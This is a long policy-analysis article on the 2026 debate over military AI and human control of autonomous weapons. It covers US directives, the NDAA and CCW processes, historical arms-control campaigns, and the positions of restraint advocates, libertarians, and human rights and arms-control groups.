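# Unusual Political Coalitions in the Debate over Military AI

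## Military AI, the rules in force and the groups that debate them

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, including in planning, supply, target selection, and weapons that fire on their own. Governments have argued for more than a decade over how much a human must decide before such a weapon kills, and for most of that time only specialists followed the argument. It drew wider attention in early 2026, when US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to give up contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

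Some limits on military AI later drew support from both American parties. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to adopt AI faster and to rewrite its main policy on autonomous weapons. Five days later, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill with new rules on human judgment over the use of force. Most of those rules came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority had accepted the Democrats' language into the base text, the draft to which committee members then offer amendments. The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of AI, so it is hard to call the bill a clear victory for people who want the military to use less of it.

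Outside Congress, the groups involved were just as varied. In 2026, many foreign-policy realists, libertarians, human rights groups and arms-control groups asked for human control over AI in war, though they disagree about much else. An unusual coalition is a set of groups that normally oppose one another but act together on one demand. A list of signatures is not enough to tell whether such coalitions changed policy or were only present when it changed.

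### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the formal decision. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, that use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for similar work.

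Targeting software does not become an autonomous weapon, however fast it works, as long as a person formally approves the strike. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what it could process before Maven. Reports on Lavender suggest that operators often treated its recommendations as if a human had made them. The distinction between the two kinds of system is therefore less clear in practice than on paper.

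Specialists usually describe the person's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack before it happens. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon finds its target and fires by itself unless she stops it. When people are *out* of the loop, nobody takes part after activation.

The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous whether or not a supervisor can stop it. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if an operator has to choose each target or specific group of targets, as with a homing missile fired at a chosen ship. Operators can switch some weapons between the two classes. The Navy's Aegis ship defences and the Army's Patriot missile batteries both have modes with different degrees of autonomy. In public debate, "fully autonomous" tends to have a narrower meaning. Human Rights Watch (2026) described Anthropic's red line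 as covering weapons that select and engage targets "with no human involvement".

### Two standards of control

Most campaigners ask for *meaningful human control*, meaning that a person understands and decides each use of force. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige anyone to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". Officials and commentators often wrongly believe that US policy requires a human in the loop, a mistake Horowitz (2025) set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

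An example shows how much the standards differ. Suppose reconnaissance finds enemy armour moving through a valley with no villages nearby. A commander checks the rules of engagement and sends an armed drone to search a ten-by-five-kilometre area for forty minutes and attack any armoured vehicle its software recognises. Jamming cuts the video link, and the drone then finds a vehicle and destroys it.

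The commander assessed the place, picked the weapon, and limited where and for how long it could operate. If the drone had passed its tests and reviews, that can satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment". The strike still fails to meet the standard of meaningful human control, because nobody looked at that vehicle beforehand and so nobody could have noticed if the crew had climbed out to surrender or if the "armoured vehicle" was a bulldozer. If the link had held and an operator had studied the picture and approved the shot, the attack would arguably have met both standards. Campaigners would doubt that if the operator had three seconds to look and received forty such requests an hour.

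Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that neither phrase has an agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness of its own phrase as deliberate, arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. When the Pentagon reissued its policy, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the same vagueness as a missed opportunity. The campaigners' phrase can also be read loosely. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes a British defence document that promises "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement", which in practice might come close to the American standard. Two people who both demand "human control" can therefore still disagree about the drone in the valley.

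### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American phrase comes from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Operators must have a readable display and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

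Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews. A provision from Congress, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the secretary of defense to give notice when the department issues such waivers.

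Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they aim at equipment and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against equipment;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jamming.

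The drone in the valley would need both reviews because it hunts a type of vehicle, and the directive does not accept a type of target as a "specific target group". A drone able to attack only one tank formation, which an operator had picked out beforehand, would count as semi-autonomous and need neither review. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

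Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version. His line-by-line review of its successor in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) found that the phrase about human judgment had not changed, but that other revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. The new text kept the limit on time, added one on area, and required new approval for substantially modified weapons. It also softened the standard for testing, which now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, where it once had to "ensure" this. Remotely supervised defensive weapons no longer needed people stationed beside them to be exempt from senior review.

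The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon, so software that only proposes targets appears to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes to close that gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad, or police and border agencies, a point that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic has pressed. Because the directive is a department policy, a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

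In 2026, sources disagreed about whether the directive still required human judgment. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that a January memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement. The Congressional Research Service, also in March, and Tan, in July, still treated it as current policy, so the memo is unlikely to have repealed it outright. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the department 90 days from June 5 to issue an updated directive and told it to review the text every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline. Senators were working from the 2023 text when they wrote their bills in May and June.

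### How the NDAA and the CCW reach decisions

A statute would be harder to undo, and Congress usually enacts such measures through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets US defense policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members expect it to pass and try to attach other measures to it.

The Armed Services Committees of the House and the Senate each write their own version of the annual defense authorization bill. The chair's staff prepares a base text, members vote on amendments, and the committee sends the result to the full chamber, which can amend it again before passing it. The Senate committee does most of this work in private, so outsiders can read the text but seldom learn who asked for a provision. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text. They can soften a provision that only one chamber wanted,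 drop it, or move it into an explanatory statement that does not have the force of law. Both chambers vote on the compromise, and the president signs or vetoes it. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and the November 2026 conference worked under the same consensus rule. A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

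By 2023 the expert group had not even agreed on how to define its subject. A clear majority of states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States was among those opposed, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). That May the United States and six other states proposed draft articles based on existing law. The group adopted neither these nor the rival proposals and settled for non-binding conclusions. Some governments and campaigners have therefore wanted to move the talks, either to a separate conference, as with the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Either move would stop objectors from blocking a treaty, but they could still refuse to join it.

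### The camps

Restraint advocates want the United States to fight fewer wars and keep fewer military commitments. They include academic realists, antiwar progressives and anti-interventionist conservatives. Their best-known think tanks in Washington are the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft and Defense Priorities.

Libertarians care most about limiting state power, including surveillance, war-making and control of private firms. Foreign-policy scholars at the Cato Institute, their leading think tank, largely share the restraint position, so the two camps overlapped long before anyone wrote a letter on AI.

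Human rights groups judge weapons by their effect on civilians, dignity and legal accountability. Human Rights Watch has worked on autonomous weapons since 2012, often with the Harvard clinic, and helped found Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty.

Arms-control groups seek negotiated or legislated limits on weapons, mainly to prevent escalation and arms races. Many began with a focus on nuclear weapons, including the Arms Control Association, which publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today*.

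People who want faster adoption oppose some or all of these groups. In the June memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and directed that no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Among the companies, Palantir runs Maven, and Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multistep tasks for commanders. Some think-tank analysts want the armed forces to build such software into their doctrine and training, as the CSIS paper recommends. Anthropic doesn't fit well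 on either side, because it sold its models to the military, which reportedly used them in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but still refused the two uses that set off the dispute.

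## How to test whether a coalition changed weapons policy

Political scientists and economists have long studied why groups with opposed politics sometimes work together and whether it matters. Four of their theories are relevant to the coalitions of 2026, although none was originally about AI.

### When opponents cooperate and when they split

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, at first from disputes over American energy and environmental policy. Their coalitions consist of officials, lobbyists, researchers and others who share beliefs about a policy field and coordinate to some degree, often for a decade or more. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible sorted those beliefs into three levels. People seldom give up their deep core beliefs, such as those about human nature and the proper role of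 government. Policy core beliefs apply them to a whole field, while secondary beliefs concern a particular rule or place and change most easily. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who wanted to develop land and people who wanted to preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion was severe.

Opponents can cooperate on something narrow, but they will probably split once a demand touches their core policy beliefs. A libertarian and a human rights lawyer may both want a person to approve each strike, yet disagree about whether the government should regulate the firms that sell the software. Such an alliance is closer to what the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) calls a coalition of convenience, a short-lived partnership around one threat or opportunity. In a review of research on social movements, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) found that existing social ties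 help coalitions to form and that trust and commitment help them to last. Restraint advocates and libertarians already knew one another, which would make it easier for them to form a coalition.

Sabatier also described a "devil shift", in which people remember defeats better than victories and come to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. He expected rival coalitions to bargain seriously only in a "hurting stalemate", when no side can accept things as they stand. Otherwise major change usually needs a shock, such as a change of government or a failure that discredits the people in charge. The Pentagon's clash with Anthropic may have been a shock of this kind. If so, it could have both changed policy and drawn a coalition together, without the coalition causing the change.

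The evidence for the framework is uneven. Zafonte and Sabatier (2004), in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, analysed 26 years of testimony on car pollution. They found that coalitions stayed fairly stable through the 1973–74 oil embargo and the 1980 elections, but found little support for the prediction that broad beliefs outlast narrow ones. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, reported both stability and defection across other studies. Dowding was harsher, judging most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial and poorly confirmed in a chapter also called *The advocacy coalition framework*. Military AI is also a new field for most of these groups, and Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) point out that in new fields beliefs have not yet settled and it is largely unclear how people will organise. The framework is probably a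 better guide to where an alliance will split than to how long it will last.

The economist Bruce Yandle focused on financial interests instead of beliefs. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed the legal competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that bootleggers, unlike Baptists, care about the details of a rule and would never back a ban on Sunday *drinking*.

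Yandle's best case is the northern spotted owl. Rules to protect the bird kept loggers out of more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own, yet its first-quarter profit rose 81 percent. For military AI, the theory is a reason to look at any contractor that already refuses some kinds of work and would gain from a law that bound its competitors too. Such a gain would not make the contractor insincere. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), another regulatory economist, who had served under several administrations, found that the kind of moral argument that won varied dramatically from one to the next.

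Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders* describes a "boomerang" pattern in campaigns that cross borders. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises how it works. Activists blocked by their own government turn to international organisations, which rally foreign governments or institutions to apply pressure from outside. Keck and Sikkink expected such networks to do best where the issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short, clear chain connects the harm to whoever is responsible. The government must also care about what the network can threaten, whether that is its aid or its reputation. On this view, American campaigners can be expected to turn to the United Nations when Washington shuts them out, and to have less success there the less Washington minds criticism. Targeting software is a poor fit for such a campaign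 because the chain from a programmer to a dead civilian is long.

Charli Carpenter asked why some weapons never become the subject of a campaign. In a 2011 article and the 2014 book *"Lost" Causes*, she compared issues that activists took up, such as landmines and blinding lasers, with ones that won far less support, such as depleted uranium shells. The amount of harm a weapon did could not explain the difference. Much depended on whether a few central organisations, above all the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, adopted the issue. They considered their own mandates and their relations with other groups when choosing, and smaller groups tend to follow them. Carpenter's theory therefore predicts who will join a campaign early better than who will later quarrel.

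### Evidence that a coalition caused a change

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case. The researcher lists each step that must have happened if the claim is true, looks for the evidence each step would have left, and does the same for rival explanations. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to remain viable, but passing proves little. Finding "smoking-gun" evidence strongly supports a claim, though its absence doesn't refute it.

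Timing can rule out some claims of influence but cannot confirm them. If a senator drafted a provision before the coalition existed, the coalition did not cause the draft, though it may have helped it pass. Distinctive wording is stronger evidence. "Meaningful human control" in a bill would point to campaigners, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not, because that is the Pentagon's own phrase. If officials say that a letter or meeting changed their minds, that is close to conclusive, especially in private notes. Public praise is weaker evidence, since politicians like to cite popular supporters of decisions they have already made.

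The hardest step is to show that no other explanation could account for the change. The armed forces may have already lost interest in the weapon, or an outside shock might have forced the change anyway. In an unusual coalition, one member may also have brought about the change alone. Crediting the coalition requires some evidence that the unlikely partner mattered, such as an undecided legislator who came to support the change after hearing from that partner. When a committee works mostly in private, the strongest conclusion available will often be that the coalition plausibly influenced the policy.

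Influence can also mean very different things. Keck and Sikkink separated several stages of it, from putting an issue on the agenda to changing how states behave. Four levels are enough for weapons policy:

1. *Getting an issue discussed.* Officials hold hearings, answer questions or take a public position they would otherwise have avoided.
2. *Getting words into a draft.* A coalition's demand appears in a bill, a committee's base text, a draft directive or a negotiating text, which others can still delete.
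3. *Getting a binding rule.* A statute, a treaty that the state has joined or a military directive obliges someone to act differently.
4. *Changing what armed forces do.* Soldiers stop using a weapon, or a commander reviews strikes that software used to pass straight through.

A campaign need not go through these stages in order. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet without any treaty, after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one. Lamberth and Scharre cite this case in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and conclude that an agreement's legal status seems to matter little to its success, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters more.

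### The landmine campaign

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, and can do so decades after a war ends. In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. The campaign brought together former soldiers and aid workers who fitted artificial limbs, and it later became a model for Stop Killer Robots.

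The first American success came on October 23, 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a defense authorization act with a one-year moratorium on exports of antipersonnel mines. In 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it for three more years. This was a binding rule, the third level. The new international campaign deserves little credit for it, because the campaign was three weeks old when Bush signed and Senator Patrick Leahy had proposed the measure earlier that year. The veterans' foundation deserves more, since it had lobbied Leahy's office before the campaign's launch. But Leahy already cared about the subject, and often spoke of meeting a boy in Central America who had lost a leg to a mine. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that veterans helped a willing senator pass a limited restriction, which left the Pentagon free to keep and use its own mines.

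The retired generals' letter is a harder test case. On April 3, 1996, fifteen former senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, published an open letter to President Bill Clinton in the *New York Times*. They called a ban on antipersonnel mines both humane and militarily responsible. On May 16, Clinton promised to seek an international ban and ordered American forces to stop using mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves, except to defend South Korea.

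The timing is consistent with the letter changing policy, but there is a strong rival explanation. In March, before the letter appeared, the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, had ordered a review of the Pentagon's opposition to a ban. Serving commanders also wanted the exceptions in Clinton's policy, for Korea and for self-destructing mines. The letter probably made it politically safer for a president with no military record to promise a ban, and had less effect on the policy's terms.

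Later events support that reading. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it outside the CCW's consensus rule. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, asked for exceptions for Korea and for the mines it packs with anti-tank weapons, and withdrew when other states refused. Clinton said he could not put American troops at risk. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which the United States never joined.

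For those states, the case that the campaign caused the change is much stronger. Campaigners demanded a complete ban when almost no government wanted one, and the treaty contains one. Canada worked openly with them and gave them a place in the talks. The ICRC, one of Carpenter's central organisations, had backed a ban since 1994. Even so, many armies had decided they could do without the weapon, and the campaign needed a friendly government to provide the venue.

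At the fourth level the American record is mixed. In the thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War, US forces reportedly used a single antipersonnel mine munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. That may reflect stigma or the kinds of wars the US fought. President Trump loosened the limits on use in 2020, President Biden restored most of them in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all worried about Russia, moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

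The coalition behaved much as Sabatier would expect. Generals and aid groups agreed on banning one weapon but still disagreed about war. Yandle's theory explains less, because no industry stood to profit much from the ban.

### Blinding lasers, and why software is harder

The ICRC began gathering experts on blinding lasers in 1989, and Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes. On September 1, 1995, the Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The CCW's parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers on October 13, before any army had come to rely on such weapons. This sequence makes it plausible that the campaigners influenced the ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a rival account, in which the ban is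 so narrow that armies give up little and may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose criteria CNAS reviews, calls the influence of advocacy and public opinion on weapons bans "far from decisive", and military value usually counts for more.

Lamberth and Scharre describe how AI software differs from both weapons. It is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a mine, so banning all military AI would be about as impractical as banning industry would have been in the nineteenth century. Nobody can be sure which uses will matter. The worst problem is that a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that does not, so inspectors cannot simply count such drones as they can count mines, and the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

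Lamberth and Scharre still think that states can prohibit particular uses. Governments banned poison gas without banning chemistry, and the laser protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whatever their power. States could also regulate what outsiders can see. For example, they could prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people by banning all small armed drones, however simple the software. But that ban would take a cheap and useful weapon from every army, and a ban on particular uses can be hard to verify, since no satellite can show whether a person or a program recommended a target. Lamberth and Scharre add that militaries give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. The United States has already used target-selection software at scale against Iran, so it may be too late for militaries to give it up easily.

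## What restraint advocates and libertarians have written

Restraint advocates criticised military AI well before the war with Iran, mainly because they expected it to make wars easier to start and more profitable to prepare for. Many libertarians also dislike those wars but do not want to regulate the companies that build the technology. The two donors who helped bring these camps together had much the same disagreement.

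### Who paid for Quincy

The Quincy Institute opened in 2019 with money from two billionaires who usually funded opposite sides of American politics. *In an Astonishing Turn, George Soros and Charles Koch Team Up* (Kinzer, 2019) reported that Soros's Open Society foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation had each given half a million dollars, and that a handful of individuals had added $800,000. The Nation gave the same figure for the two foundations but credited Kinzer with the story, so it may not be independent confirmation. Kinzer's column originally named both Koch brothers as funders, as did The Washington Post, but a later correction to the column named only Charles.

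Andrew Bacevich, a retired Army colonel who co-founded the Quincy Institute, said it would "invite both progressives and anti-interventionist conservatives" to consider a less militarised policy. In *2¾ Cheers for the New Quincy Institute* (2019), Scott Horton of the libertarian site Antiwar.com admitted that a joint Soros and Koch project sounded scary, but welcomed it because he trusted the founders, including Bacevich.

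Quincy was a small part of Koch's spending on foreign policy. His foundation gave $3.7 million to a single programme at Harvard and MIT, according to *The Koch Foundation Is Trying to Reshape Foreign Policy. With Liberal Allies* (Gage, 2019). He also co-founded the Cato Institute in the 1970s. Defense Priorities says it is funded by donations from individuals and foundations and takes no government money, but the statement does not name the donors.

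None of this shows that donors chose anyone's position on AI. The goals Kinzer expected Quincy to pursue included leaving Afghanistan and Syria, returning to the nuclear deal with Iran and cutting the defense budget, but did not include anything on AI.

### The restraint argument

Jennifer Kavanagh, who directs military analysis at Defense Priorities, gave the core of the argument in TIME's *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026): "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." A government that can send machines loses fewer soldiers, so it faces fewer objections at home. The article's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a conventional Navy ship to break through would be a daring step. Sending an uncrewed submersible feels less confrontational, and so does China's decision to sink it. Each side could take several such steps and end up in a war that neither would have chosen.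 Kavanagh added that the situation is worse because neither side can see clearly what the other is doing.

Responsible Statecraft's 2024 article *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* described how technology firms used the fear of falling behind China to fight off regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who had favoured AI rules changed their position once he mentioned China. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at Quincy, and Michael Brenes found the same theme inside the Pentagon in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024). In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to produce large numbers of cheap high-tech weapons to counter China. She was speaking to an association of the contractors who would profit from building them.

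By January 2026 the preference for speed was official. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Hartung and Janet Abou-Elias, another Quincy researcher, quoted a Pentagon memo's judgment that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend. They wrote that the memo had no detailed guidance on obeying the laws of war or leaving Congress time for oversight. They published an updated version in April, during the war with Iran.

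China's military programme is real, though. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. They found prototypes of AI that could pilot combat vehicles and identify and strike targets. A firm can exaggerate a real threat to sell weapons, and evidence about who profits does not show how large the threat is.

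The evidence about profit is nevertheless the most detailed part of the restraint case. Hartung and Brenes describe an industry that shrank from more than fifty major contractors in the 1980s to five after mergers that the Pentagon encouraged. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) traces the usual account of these mergers to a 1993 Pentagon dinner for about two dozen executives, known as "the Last Supper". Newer firms such as Palantir and Anduril present themselves as the solution to this consolidation, but Palantir told regulators that it wanted to supply "the central operating system for all U.S. defense programs".

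Venture capital firms pay for much of this work and want a large return. Nobody seems to know how much they have invested. Hartung and Brenes found press estimates ranging from about $6 billion a year for military and aerospace firms to $33 billion in 2022 for defense startups alone, and blamed a lack of transparency. The investors and startups have hired dozens of former officers. A loophole lets retired officers who join venture capital firms approach their old offices, because the law does not count them as lobbyists. In Responsible Statecraft, Hartung accepted that the technology executives see themselves as patriots.

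Hartung also doubts that the weapons will work as promised. In Vietnam the Army expected sensors and computers to transform the battlefield, but the other side built fake bridges and other decoys. After the 1991 Gulf War, contractors boasted that one laser-guided bomb destroyed one target, but government auditors found that each target destroyed had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

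This seems to clash with Kavanagh's argument, since a weapon that fails can hardly make war cheap. Both can be right if leaders believe the promises when they decide to fight and learn only later that the weapons fall short. Events have since weakened some of the doubts about performance. In 2024 Hartung and Brenes quoted an admiral's hope of hitting "1,000 targets in 24 hours" as an example of the Pentagon's optimism. Two years later American forces reportedly did this in Iran with the help of targeting software, though they did not use the drone swarms the admiral had in mind, and he was talking about China. Hartung and Brenes's larger point, that hitting targets is not the same as achieving a war's purpose, still holds.

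Their remedies mostly concerned money. They wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, force private investors to disclose more, and make it harder for officials to move into the industry. They warned against removing people from decisions to kill, but did not propose requiring a human to approve each strike. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Hartung later called the Democrats' 2026 bills on military AI "flawed" but gave their sponsors credit for starting a debate. He seems to see human control as a useful demand within a larger effort to shrink the arms business.

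### Does autonomy make war likelier?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), a group of AI researchers, reached much the same conclusion as Kavanagh. They expect autonomous weapons to make attacking politically easier, which would make "low intensity" conflicts between well-matched powers more likely, and any of these could grow into a wider war. Their forecast rests on reasoning, and nobody can yet check it against past wars because no country has fought one mainly with autonomous weapons.

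Remotely piloted aircraft are the nearest substitute, and one incident supports both sides. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane nearby. Trump prepared to strike back, then called off the attack, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a crew apparently made Iran more willing to shoot and Trump more willing to let it pass. If that pattern is common, autonomous weapons could cause more clashes without more wars.

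Powerful states could already fight at little risk to themselves before autonomy arrived. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 with piloted aircraft and lost nobody in combat. Replacing those pilots would change little for the United States in a war against a weak opponent. Autonomy would matter more on the ground, where American casualties have done most to turn voters against wars, and for smaller states that could not previously afford an air force.

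Targeting software does not keep soldiers out of danger, but it lets commanders attack many more targets in the first days of a war, which might encourage leaders to expect a short one. It is not publicly known whether this influenced the decision to attack Iran. The restraint argument is therefore fairly convincing about small, deniable or remote operations. Its claim about large wars depends on how often small clashes escalate, and the 2019 incident did not.

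### Restraint with fewer troops and more drones

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argue that restraint suits the AI era. They start from the usual restraint premise that nuclear weapons and a favourable position already protect the United States. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it grew large enough to threaten the American homeland, so Washington could concentrate on its economy. If machines can replace soldiers and algorithms can replace intelligence officers, the armed forces could shrink, and the defence budget might too.

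CSIS's *Drone Substitutes* makes a more specific proposal to place new drone formations in the Army Reserve and National Guard. This would lower personnel costs while a smaller force continued to support allies.

Defense Priorities has its own reasons to find this attractive. In *Aligning global military posture with U.S. interests*, Kavanagh and Caldwell (2025) proposed cutting American forces in Europe from about 90,000 to roughly their level before Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine, and removing most ground troops from South Korea. Allies such as Japan and the Philippines would take over more of the front line. Dan Caldwell, who had briefly advised Hegseth at the Pentagon, complained to Politico that the department still gave most of its attention to "major prestige acquisition programs" such as the F-35 jet. Hartung has the opposite worry, that the military is changing too fast.

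Taiwan is the clearest case for drones as a defence. A Stimson Center article recounts that in 2026 America's de facto ambassador there urged the island to become "a hornet's nest" of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. In *Fighting China, Fast and Slow*, the think tank's Kelly Grieco and Maximillian Bremer proposed using autonomous cargo aircraft to keep forces supplied when China's missiles threatened ordinary transport. CNAS (2026), which is not a restraint group, drew up a plan for layers of drones to attack an invasion fleet, the last two covering the final five kilometres to the shore and the beaches. If allies could stop an invasion this way, fewer Americans would have to be within range.

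The plan creates a problem for the alliance with human rights groups. An invading force would try to jam the drones' radio links, leaving the drones to choose targets alone. Restraint advocates who rely on such a defence may therefore have to give up meaningful human control. They could argue that the drones would attack only warships in a narrow strait, which is easier to justify than searching for targets in a town.

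The hoped-for savings have not appeared either. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the Pentagon's main effort on such weapons, began with $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the department requested $54.6 billion for the group, more than the $52.8 billion it requested for the Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. That money has been requested, not spent, but Hartung and Brenes predicted in 2024 that the Pentagon would enlarge its budget to pay for new weapons alongside old ones. Kavanagh warned in an article carried by Common Dreams that a new combatant command for autonomous warfare would "duplicate functions provided elsewhere". Turse (2026) argued in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Hegseth's plans also invited conflicts of interest.

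Contractors gain from the defensive version too, since Anduril and Shield AI have already invested in Taiwan. That weakens the argument that a weapon must be bad policy if these companies want to sell it. Restraint advocates disagree mainly about whether Washington would use the machines to bring troops home or to keep its old commitments more cheaply. Lonergan and Jensen themselves worry that American military operations seem to be increasing.

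### Libertarians on war, surveillance and private firms

Libertarians who write mainly against war tend to blame the people who start wars more than the software used in them. Libertarian Guide's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly*, a repost of a 2024 article apparently from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes how Israeli and American forces used AI to find targets far faster than human staff could. But it calls AI a tool that helps people do what they already want. On this view, the best protection against AI warfare is to keep the country out of wars, and requiring a person to authorize strikes would do little to restrain a president who wants them.

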